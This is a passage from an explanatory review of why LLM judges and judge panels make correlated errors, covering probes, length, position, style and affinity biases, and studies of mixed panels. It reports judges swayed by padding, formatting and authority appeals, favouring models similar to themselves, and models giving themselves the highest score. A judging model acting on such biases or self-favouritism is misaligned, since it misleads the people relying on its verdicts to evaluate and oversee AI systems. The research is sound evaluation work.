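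The family comparison uses linear probes instead of the models' own answers. To build a probe, the researchers add the question "Is this claim true?" to each claim, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They record the activations, the numbers the model's final layer computes, at the "Yes" or "No" and subtract one set from the other. They then train the probe, a simple classifier, on these differences, using claims labelled true or false.

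They trained two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe averages the differences separately for true and false claims, then classifies a new claim by which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups.

Errors were no more independent with probes than with answers, even though two models can reach the same wrong answer through different internal processing. With thresholds set so that both methods accepted equally many claims, the mean φ was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for answers. False agreement, where both models in a pair accept the same false claim, still fell from 13.3% of false claims with answers to 9.1% with probes. As with the logistic probes described earlier, nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy.

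### Lower correlation, similar false agreement

Pairing models from different families cut the mean φ of mass-mean probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the reason is that OLMo and GPT-J each contributed only one model, so they could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made those pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with just the other three families. The table splits false agreement into the amount expected by chance, given the models' error rates, and the amount due to correlation.

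| Probe and type of pair | φ | Expected by chance | Due to correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.364 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.295 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.421 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.378 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Pairing judges from different families affects only the part of false agreement due to correlation, about half of the total. Cutting that part by a fifth would lower the total by only about one percentage point. Among pairs of similar-sized models, neither the drop in φ nor the drop in false agreement was statistically significant, although that subset has only 72 combinations.

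Accuracy affects both parts. Suppose two probes each accept 21% of false claims, close to the average for mass-mean probes, and have a φ of 0.36. The formula for false agreement then gives 10.4% as the share of false claims that both accept. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.7%. Reducing both error rates from 21% to 18% at a φ of 0.36 has about the same effect. If the second probe came from another family and accepted 27% of false claims, its higher error rate would cancel the benefit of the lower φ.

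False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between families. Choosing the least correlated pair was a poor strategy. That pair had 4.9% false agreement on the simple facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, and 12.8% on the questions about a passage, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose errors overlapped more by chance.

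The best cross-family pair matched or beat the best same-family pair on four of the five datasets. This supports mixing families less than it seems to, because 82 of the 105 possible pairs cross families, and the best of 82 will usually beat the best of 23 even if family makes no difference. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, most of the advantage remained.

It is unclear how far these results apply to judge panels. A panel uses models' verdicts, which may depend more on the developer than the models' activations do. The two probes in each pair were also trained on the same labelled claims, which could make them share errors regardless of model family. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered φ by 0.043 for logistic probes and made no clear difference for mass-mean probes. False agreement did not change in either case. The models also assessed fixed claims, and Gorbett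 and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing.

### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

The consistency floor is a minimum for false agreement that doesn't require gold labels. It counts the pairs of opposite claims where both judges accept both claims. Gorbett and colleagues took most of the opposites from the datasets, for example by answering a yes-or-no question both ways. They left out the misconceptions because pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one would have required the labels.

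The floor caught 71% to 98% of false agreement in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. The share was high partly because the models tended to say yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. With the threshold raised to match the probes, the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%. The remaining false agreement was mainly on claims where at least one member of the pair accepted the false version and rejected the true one.

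Without extra assumptions, further analysis of unlabelled verdicts cannot raise this minimum, because the verdicts don't show whether a model that accepted only one claim of a pair accepted the true one or the false one. In three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the minimum was only 2% to 11%.

The researchers also trained a classifier to find false agreements among the claims that both probes accepted. With mass-mean probes, it ranked a false agreement above a correct one 82% of the time. Using only the better model's activations worked slightly better than using both models' activations, and the logistic probes, trained only to tell true from false, reached 90%. Reading one model more accurately again helped more than adding a second model. On datasets it had not seen in training, the classifier reached about 64%.

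### Shared origins

A model released by one developer may get much of its behaviour from another developer's work. In one documented case, Perplexity built its Decider on a Qwen base and used an OpenAI model in training it. A panel of the Decider, a Qwen model and an OpenAI model would therefore not have three separate origins, even though each model comes from a different developer.

In the broader Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points, slightly more than sharing a company did. Models from different developers can therefore have a common ancestor. A hidden link might also explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 make almost identical errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of none.

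Models from the same developer can also be less similar than models from different developers. In the comparison by Goel and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to its developer's Mamba model.

Three other explanations for similarity across brands are plausible, but these studies do not test them.

Overlapping web data could teach separate models the same falsehoods. This would fit the small effect of model family, since a misconception repeated across the web would appear in every developer's training data. Gorbett and colleagues similarly suggest that errors cluster on popular misconceptions and misleading surface cues that are hard for every model, but they did not trace any error to its source.

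A model trained on another model's outputs could pick up that model's particular mistakes as well as common ones. If so, it should share more errors with that model than with other equally accurate models. Researchers could test this on models whose developers disclose where their training examples came from. A high correlation between the errors of two developers' models does not by itself show that one learned from the other.

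Similar post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could lead judges to draw the same boundaries between verdicts. Goel and colleagues measured a rise in CAPA after instruction tuning, which would fit this explanation, but they only suggested similar tuning data as the cause. Post-training could also make families differ. The gap in coupling between same-family and cross-family pairs is widest on toxic comments, where a developer's own safety policy might matter most. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the gap to each family's training data, post-training and architecture, but they did not vary any of these.

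Models might also become alike without a common source. Kim and colleagues cite research that translates one model's embeddings (its numerical representations of text) into another's, and suggest this points to a possible mechanism for correlated errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models that differ in one respect at a time, such as how much their web data overlaps, and compare their errors on the same items.

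## Biases that judges share

Researchers can seldom control how a developer trains a model, but they can easily edit the answers a judge reads. If padding an answer changes the verdict, the judge is responding to length. Two judges that respond to length in the same way will tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of answers. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a systematic response to an irrelevant feature a judgment bias. It distinguishes this from a judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which answer is better.

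### How a shared preference correlates errors

Suppose two judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers. The better answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Both judges tend to prefer longer answers, so each is wrong on 5% of the pairs where the better answer is longer and 25% of the pairs where it is shorter. Their errors are otherwise independent.

| Better answer | Pairs | Expected errors by each judge | Expected joint errors |
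|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 500 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Shorter | 500 | 125 | 31.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 32.5 |

Each judge is wrong on 15% of all pairs, so fully independent judges would share 22.5 errors. The error correlation is

φ = (0.0325 − 0.0225) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.08

Each judge is five times as likely to err when the better answer is shorter, yet φ is only about 0.08. The mean φ on Kohli's four tests was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a length bias like this would explain only a small part of that correlation. Even if the judges were never wrong when the better answer was longer and were wrong 30% of the time when it was shorter, φ would be only 0.18.

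Even a small correlation between judges' errors can make a large panel wrong more often. Nine judges with this bias would produce a wrong majority on 2.4% of pairs, compared with 0.6% for nine independent judges that are each wrong on 15% of pairs.

The direction of the bias also matters. If the second judge preferred shorter answers to the same degree, the pair would share only 12.5 errors and φ would be −0.08. Mixing judges with opposite preferences would therefore be better than mixing independent ones.

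The example assumes that the bias raises the risk of error equally on every pair where the better answer is shorter. In practice, it may change verdicts only on pairs that a judge finds close, and both judges may find the same pairs close. Suppose both judges wrongly choose the longer answer on the same 105 of those 500 pairs, and err independently on 5% of all the others. Their error rates are almost unchanged, but they now share about 107 errors and φ is 0.67. An audit that reports only the average strength of each judge's bias can't distinguish these two cases.

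### Length

Two audits from 2026 reached very different conclusions about length bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, so the expected verdict was a tie, but one averaged 64 words and the other 178. A judge's score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one, so +1 means it always chose the longer answer.

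Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured length bias in 21 judges, using 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench in which the answers had not been padded for the test. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they conclude that length bias is now small under a standard pairwise prompt.

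All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so the choice of models can't explain the contrast.

| Judge | Soumik, plain prompt | Soumik, step-by-step prompt | Norman and colleagues, correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.0035 |

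The results probably differ mostly because the pairs differ. The answers in MT-Bench vary in quality as well as length, and quality decides many of the verdicts. In Soumik's pairs, both answers have the same content, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. A judge could therefore choose the longer of two equally good answers most of the time and still show a low correlation between length and verdict on ordinary pairs.

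The correlation between answer length and verdict is a poor measure of bias without a human baseline. Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so a judge that followed quality alone could have a positive correlation. A value near zero shows that length hardly predicted the verdict, but length could still have affected it.

The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, but 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising because they used one prompt and one measure, and turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models.

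Soumik's results don't firmly establish that Claude or GPT-4o prefers shorter answers. Claude's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer on only six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two pairs. All five judges leaned towards the longer answer when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, and again when the prompt added a rubric and the judges saw each pair in both orders. A panel that relied on Claude to offset other judges' preference for longer answers could therefore lose that benefit if the prompt changed.

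Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the full version at least 88% of the time. The bias toward longer answers therefore matters mainly when the extra words add little.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judge models it compared favoured longer responses, but the fourth, Skywork, did not.

Newer judges seem to lean the other way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They counted how many verdicts changed when they altered a pair, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the original pair. They classed a judge as biased if the lower end of the 95% interval for this excess was above 5 verdicts in 100.

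All five judges, which came from four developers, were biased against padding when it was added to the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. This shared bias would make the judges err together when the better answer is also the wordier one. Many tests would miss it because they pad only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding looks robust or even more accurate.

But some of these changed verdicts may not be mistakes. Both answers to each question were correct and complete, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding that answer could remove its advantage, and the original gold label would then no longer apply.

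### Position

To measure position bias, researchers usually show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and count how often it picks the one shown first. A judge with no position bias would pick it half the time. Norman and colleagues found that the share differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the largest difference among the 21 judges. Two models from the same developer can therefore differ greatly. These figures are absolute distances, so they don't show whether different families favour the same position.

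Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04, in any of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order is more likely to affect the verdict when the answers differ but are hard to rank.

Position bias is much weaker in newer language models. For each of the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the test did, compared with 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o. All eight decision models they tested showed position bias, so replacing a language model with a cheaper decision model can reintroduce it.

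A shared preference for the first answer makes judges' errors coincide more often than chance only if the judges see the answers in the same order. If each judge in the earlier example is wrong on 5% of pairs when the better answer comes first and 25% when it comes second, two judges that always see the same order share 32.5 errors in 1,000 pairs, as before. If the order is drawn separately for each judge, one judge's errors are unrelated to the order the other saw, so they share 22.5 errors and φ is 0. If the second judge always sees the reverse of the first judge's order, they share 12.5. Changing the order does not reduce the errors that judges share because they prefer longer answers, since the same answer is longer for every judge.

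If judges share a bias towards the first answer, randomising the order of each pair won't stop them from making the same mistakes when they all see the same order. The test would be fair on average to answers in either position, but the judges would still err together whenever the better answer came second.

On RewardBench, Kohli's nine judges tended to favour the first answer, even though the order was random and the prompt was meant to discourage position bias. If all nine received each pair in the same order, this preference would have contributed to their error correlation.

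Position bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlated errors. MNLI and SNLI ask for a label and don't present competing answers in any order, yet the judges' errors on them were nearly as correlated. AlphaNLI could be affected by position, because the judge chooses between two explanations and could prefer the first, although Kohli describes all the inference tests as immune to position effects.

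Showing every judge both orders removes more of the position bias but costs twice as much. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the decision models' probabilities over the two orders, the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

Soumik instead recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons in which one answer is clearly better, this rule lowered accuracy for all five judges because a judge that was right in only one order received no credit. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Choosing the order at random for each judge separately avoids both the extra calls and the extra ties. Each judge is still biased, but the judges are less likely to make the same errors.

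### Style

The largest bias in Soumik's audit was a preference for Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, over plain prose with the same content. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. The scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

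Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik compared the judges with two people on 30 of the pairs. The people chose Markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This baseline is rough, because Soumik was one of the two people and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, but it suggests that most of the judges favoured formatting more than readers do.

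The preference also depended on the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose Markdown for questions about mathematics and reasoning. For creative writing, Claude had no preference, and GPT-4o preferred prose by 0.45. A panel could therefore share a strong formatting bias on technical questions but very little bias on creative writing. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the overall scores to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

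Zhou and colleagues tested how formatting, confident wording and emotional tone affect judges. They started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Another model then rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. The length column comes from the same benchmark.

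| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident wording | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Every family got some verdicts wrong because of each feature, but the families differed in which features misled them most. Formatting misled Claude more often than length did, while the opposite was true of o4-mini. A panel of these two judges would therefore have some protection against these biases, which can't be seen from their average scores.

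These percentages count changes in only one direction, so they overstate how strongly the features attract the better judges. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291. Much of its apparent bias may therefore be ordinary instability or a side effect of the rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

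The benchmark may also understate shared error. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice. They wanted to remove rewrites that had made the worse answer better, but this filter would also remove a valid pair if the added feature led Gemini to choose the worse answer. It would be especially likely to remove pairs that mislead nearly every judge.

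Lukassen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about whether judges go wrong on the same pairs. They rewrote either the better or the worse answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The change in tone affected the verdicts of the 2026 judges about as much as those of the 2024 judges. The prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a language-model judge's verdict changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none.

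This is much closer to the earlier case with a φ of 0.67 than to the one with 0.08. A bias that affects only a modest share of verdicts can produce a high correlation if it affects the same verdicts for every judge. The worked example's estimate is reasonable for a bias that acts evenly across pairs, but may be far too low for emotional tone.

The pattern extends to judges of different designs. Across the tests, largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of decision models and of the 2026 language models, and the correlation between the two sets of prompt effects was 0.95. The prompt explained about 40% of the variation in changed verdicts.

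The decision models' probabilities help explain why judges change their verdicts on the same pairs. On most tests, the added feature changed 30% of verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. If judges find the same pairs close, a preference they share will change their verdicts on those pairs. An invented citation added to the better answer and an emotional tone often changed confident verdicts too.

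Some of the rewrites may have made a good answer worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and an angry or fearful explanation may also be less clear. If so, the judges were right to change their verdicts together, and these changes would be wrongly counted as shared errors because the gold label was outdated. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only human judgments of the rewritten answers could settle the question. The same doubt applies to the citations, because some were so implausible that a careful reader might mark the answer down.

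Judges also respond to comments placed around the answers. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models with false appeals to authority, claims about what most people believe, statements of the user's preference and distracting text. Every model's accuracy was below 91% with at least one of the four. The lowest accuracy was 50.5%, for DeepSeek-V3 with appeals to authority, and the highest was 97.0%, for Kimi K2.5 with distracting text. These figures also reflect how well each model can answer the questions.

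Models that share a base model can differ in this kind of bias. When a note stated that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 more than expected by chance.

### Similarity to the judge

Affinity bias is a judge's tendency to score a model higher the more that model's errors resemble its own. Goel and colleagues tested for it by having nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families score 39 models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Each judge then marked the free-text answers right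 or wrong without a reference answer.

Judges marked a larger share of answers right for models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the nine judges. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. Similarity therefore accounted for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy did not explain.

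In one case, the bias reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as right, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it comes from the multiple-choice test, and a model may do relatively better or worse when it has to write its own answer. These differences could create the bias only if they were correlated with similarity to the judge, which is possible within a family but less likely across all 39 models.

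Kim and colleagues studied a simpler kind of judge, which gave a model credit whenever they both chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question. On HELM, they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself.

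Both effects follow from how the judge assigns credit:

judged accuracy = true accuracy − share of questions where the model is right and the judge is wrong + share where both give the same wrong answer

In the following invented example, the judge is wrong on 10% of questions.

| Model | True accuracy | Model right, judge wrong | Same wrong answer | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate than the judge | 95% | 6% | 3% | 92% |
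| Less accurate, very similar to the judge | 70% | 2% | 6% | 74% |
| Less accurate, less similar | 70% | 3% | 4% | 71% |

The strongest model loses credit because it is often right where the judge is wrong. The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the one that shares more of the judge's mistakes scores three points higher. The gap between that model and the strongest one shrinks from 25 points to 18.

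Affinity bias could come from taste or from shared false beliefs. A judge might prefer the vocabulary or structure of models trained like itself. It might also mark a false answer as right because it would have given that answer too. Taste can't play a part in Kim and colleagues' work, because the judge never reads the other model's text. All the undeserved credit there comes from identical wrong answers, although some of these could match by chance or because both models picked the same tempting option.

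Goel and colleagues' results also suggest shared false beliefs, but less conclusively. Their similarity score comes from multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't directly measure writing style, and the judges had to rely on their own knowledge to mark the free-text answers. But models that make the same mistakes may also write similarly, particularly if they come from one developer, so a preference for familiar prose could explain some of the correlation.

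Two experiments would help show whether the bias comes from false beliefs or from a preference for a certain style of prose. Giving the judges a correct reference answer should remove most of the bias if false beliefs cause it, but should make little difference if style does. Rewriting all the answers in one neutral style should remove most of the bias only if style causes it. Researchers could also check whether the undeserved marks fall mainly on questions where the judge chose the same wrong answer itself.

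The cause of a shared bias also determines whether a mixed panel can correct it. If each judge favors the prose of its own developer's models, these preferences will partly cancel in a vote. If all the judges have learned the same wrong answer, voting won't correct the error, and every judge will mark down a new model that has learned the right one.

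## Evidence that mixed panels help

Voting can't remove a mistake that every judge makes, but a panel can still do better than the single judge it replaces. The result depends on which judge that is. A panel may beat its average member, or a large judge chosen in advance, and still lose to whichever judge turns out to be best on the test.

### The 2024 jury

Verga and colleagues tested their jury of three small models on question answering and on ranking chatbots. For question answering, each judge read a reference answer and a model's answer, and marked the model's answer right or wrong. Annotators at Cohere supplied the gold labels by deciding whether the model's answer contained the reference answer. The table gives agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

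| Questions | GPT-4 | Jury's average member | Jury's best member | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 and its own average member on all three sets. It beat its best member on two of them, by small margins. Its ranking of chatbots was also the closest to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models' replies. The correlation was 0.917, compared with 0.883 for both Haiku and GPT-3.5 and 0.817 for both Command R and GPT-4.

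Part of the jury's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. This closed almost three quarters of the gap to the jury, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

The jury also reduced favouritism. On questions that take several searches to answer, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge gave a model with the accuracy the annotators gave it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge got its highest score from itself.

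### The best judge in hindsight

Nobody can identify the best judge on a task without gold labels for that task. Without them, the fair comparison for a panel is its members' average accuracy, which is the accuracy to expect from picking a member at random. Reputation is a poor substitute for labels, since GPT-4 was the obvious choice in 2024 and came last on two of the three sets above.

Even a small labelled sample may not be enough to identify the more accurate judge. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of items, another is right on 88%, and their errors have a φ of 0.4. On 100 labelled items, the better judge will score higher only about 72% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. It takes about 1,000 items to raise that to 97%.

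Most users therefore don't need a panel to outperform its best member. Scarinci and colleagues' panel did so on product data, while Kohli's panel of nine judges failed to on three of four tests.

Labels from past items can also improve how a panel combines its answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of various events and learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions. The test used 94 questions whose outcomes came after every model's training data ended. Douven measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). The weighted combination scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average, and did better than every single model. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and had almost no relation to the models' accuracy.

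However, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Each individual model did worse than that, and the weighted combination did only slightly better. The combination beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage over the average came from large improvements on a minority of questions.

### Agreement between models that solve the same problem

Judges normally read the answers they assess, but in *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had the panel's members solve each problem themselves. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates, and Liu selected the candidate that matched the most panel answers.

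The table compares this method with taking the most common of the 12 candidates and with having Qwen score its own candidates from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was right, which is the most any selection method could achieve.

| Benchmark | Problems | Most common candidate | Qwen's own scores | Panel | Any candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
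| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only six problems. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is more reliable, and the gain on GPQA is not statistically significant. When DeepSeek wrote the candidates instead, the panel again clearly beat the most common candidate on AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and MMLU-Pro, and this time on GPQA too. On MATH-500, the panel did at least as well as four reward models trained to recognise good solutions, which scored between 92.8% and 95.6%.

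Some of the improvement comes from adding stronger models, which would help even if their errors were highly correlated with Qwen's. To remove this effect, Liu compared panels of different models with panels of repeated answers from each of those models, so that average accuracy was equal. The panels of different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. The evidence that independent errors caused the gain therefore comes mainly from one set of 30 problems.

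Liu also measured φ for three kinds of panel. It averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different developers. By the formula for effective votes, four-member panels of these kinds would be worth 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 votes respectively. Most of the improvement came from using different models instead of repeating one. Mixing developers lowered φ further on only two of the five benchmarks Liu compared, and raised it slightly on the other three.

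### Shared difficulty and shared wrong answers

Liu explains these results with a model that has two parts. The first is varying difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, with p as the probability that a model solves a given problem. Its average is the models' mean accuracy, and it varies just enough to produce the measured φ. The second part is a popular wrong answer. A model that fails gives this answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. For M models,

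rate of unanimous error = sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ

Suppose four models are each right on 80% of problems and have a φ of 0.5. If p follows a beta distribution, as Liu assumes, all four will be wrong on 7.0% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If half of all wrong answers are the popular one, the four will agree on it for 0.4% of problems. If every wrong answer is the popular one, as is always the case for judges that return pass or fail, they will agree on it for 7.0%.

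With separate shares for several popular wrong answers, the model predicted the accuracy of a four-model vote with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the model's inputs hadn't come from the same labelled answers, but taking the shares of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks worked about as well. The largest errors were on AIME, where the model predicted 76% and 53% and the vote scored 70% and 43%. This may be partly because the formula counts every tie that includes the right answer as a success.

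The four models agreed on the same wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. Liu read the six GPQA cases. In two, the models' answer was correct but the grading program had failed to recognise it. In another, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

### Better ranking with lower accuracy

On AIME 2024, mixed panels were more accurate than repeated answers from one model, but their level of agreement was a worse guide to whether the majority answer was right. Liu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right majority answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for the mixed panels.

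An invented example with 100 problems shows how this can happen.

| | Right, unanimous | Right, split vote | Wrong, unanimous | Wrong, split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Mixed panel | 50 | 25 | 3 | 22 |

The panel is right on 75 problems and the single model on 60. But a third of the panel's right answers and most of its wrong ones come from split votes, so its AUROC is only 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the single model. Liu calls the single model's agreement better calibrated, but AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration, and in this example the panel's unanimous answers are more reliable (94% right, against 86% for the single model).

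Liu instead argues that a single model gives a clearer signal because it repeats its errors consistently. This explanation seems incomplete, because an error repeated every time looks exactly like a confident right answer.

### Choosing members by how they write

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose a panel without gold labels and without regard to developers. They collected responses from their 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. If C is the size of a compressed text, the distance between responses x and y is

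[C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Similar texts have a smaller distance, because the compressor can reuse patterns from one when it encodes the other. Length and choice of characters also affect the result, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes of each response. They kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict, which reflects how the models order and structure their text.

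The test used the 200 possible groups of five models whose members differed most by this measure. It covered ten benchmarks with checkable answers, and an answer needed three of the five votes. The selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for random groups of equally accurate models. This is a reduction of about a tenth, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 2.17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The selected groups gave 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6 for the random groups, and the remaining questions had no majority.

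The improvement is modest, but it requires no labels. The prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks, so the measure seems to capture something that persists across tasks. Requiring four votes removed the benefit. The selected groups then answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The comparison also holds the members' accuracy equal, which a user without labels can't do. A user who chose models only by writing style could pick weaker ones and lose more than they gained from the diversity.

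### Agreement as a sign of correctness

In the earlier example, judges A and B agreed on 870 of the 1,000 questions and were both wrong on 30 of those. An answer they agreed on therefore had a 3.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for one judge alone. If their errors had been independent and their wrong answers evenly spread, the chance would have been 0.4%. When A and B disagreed, each was wrong 54% of the time.

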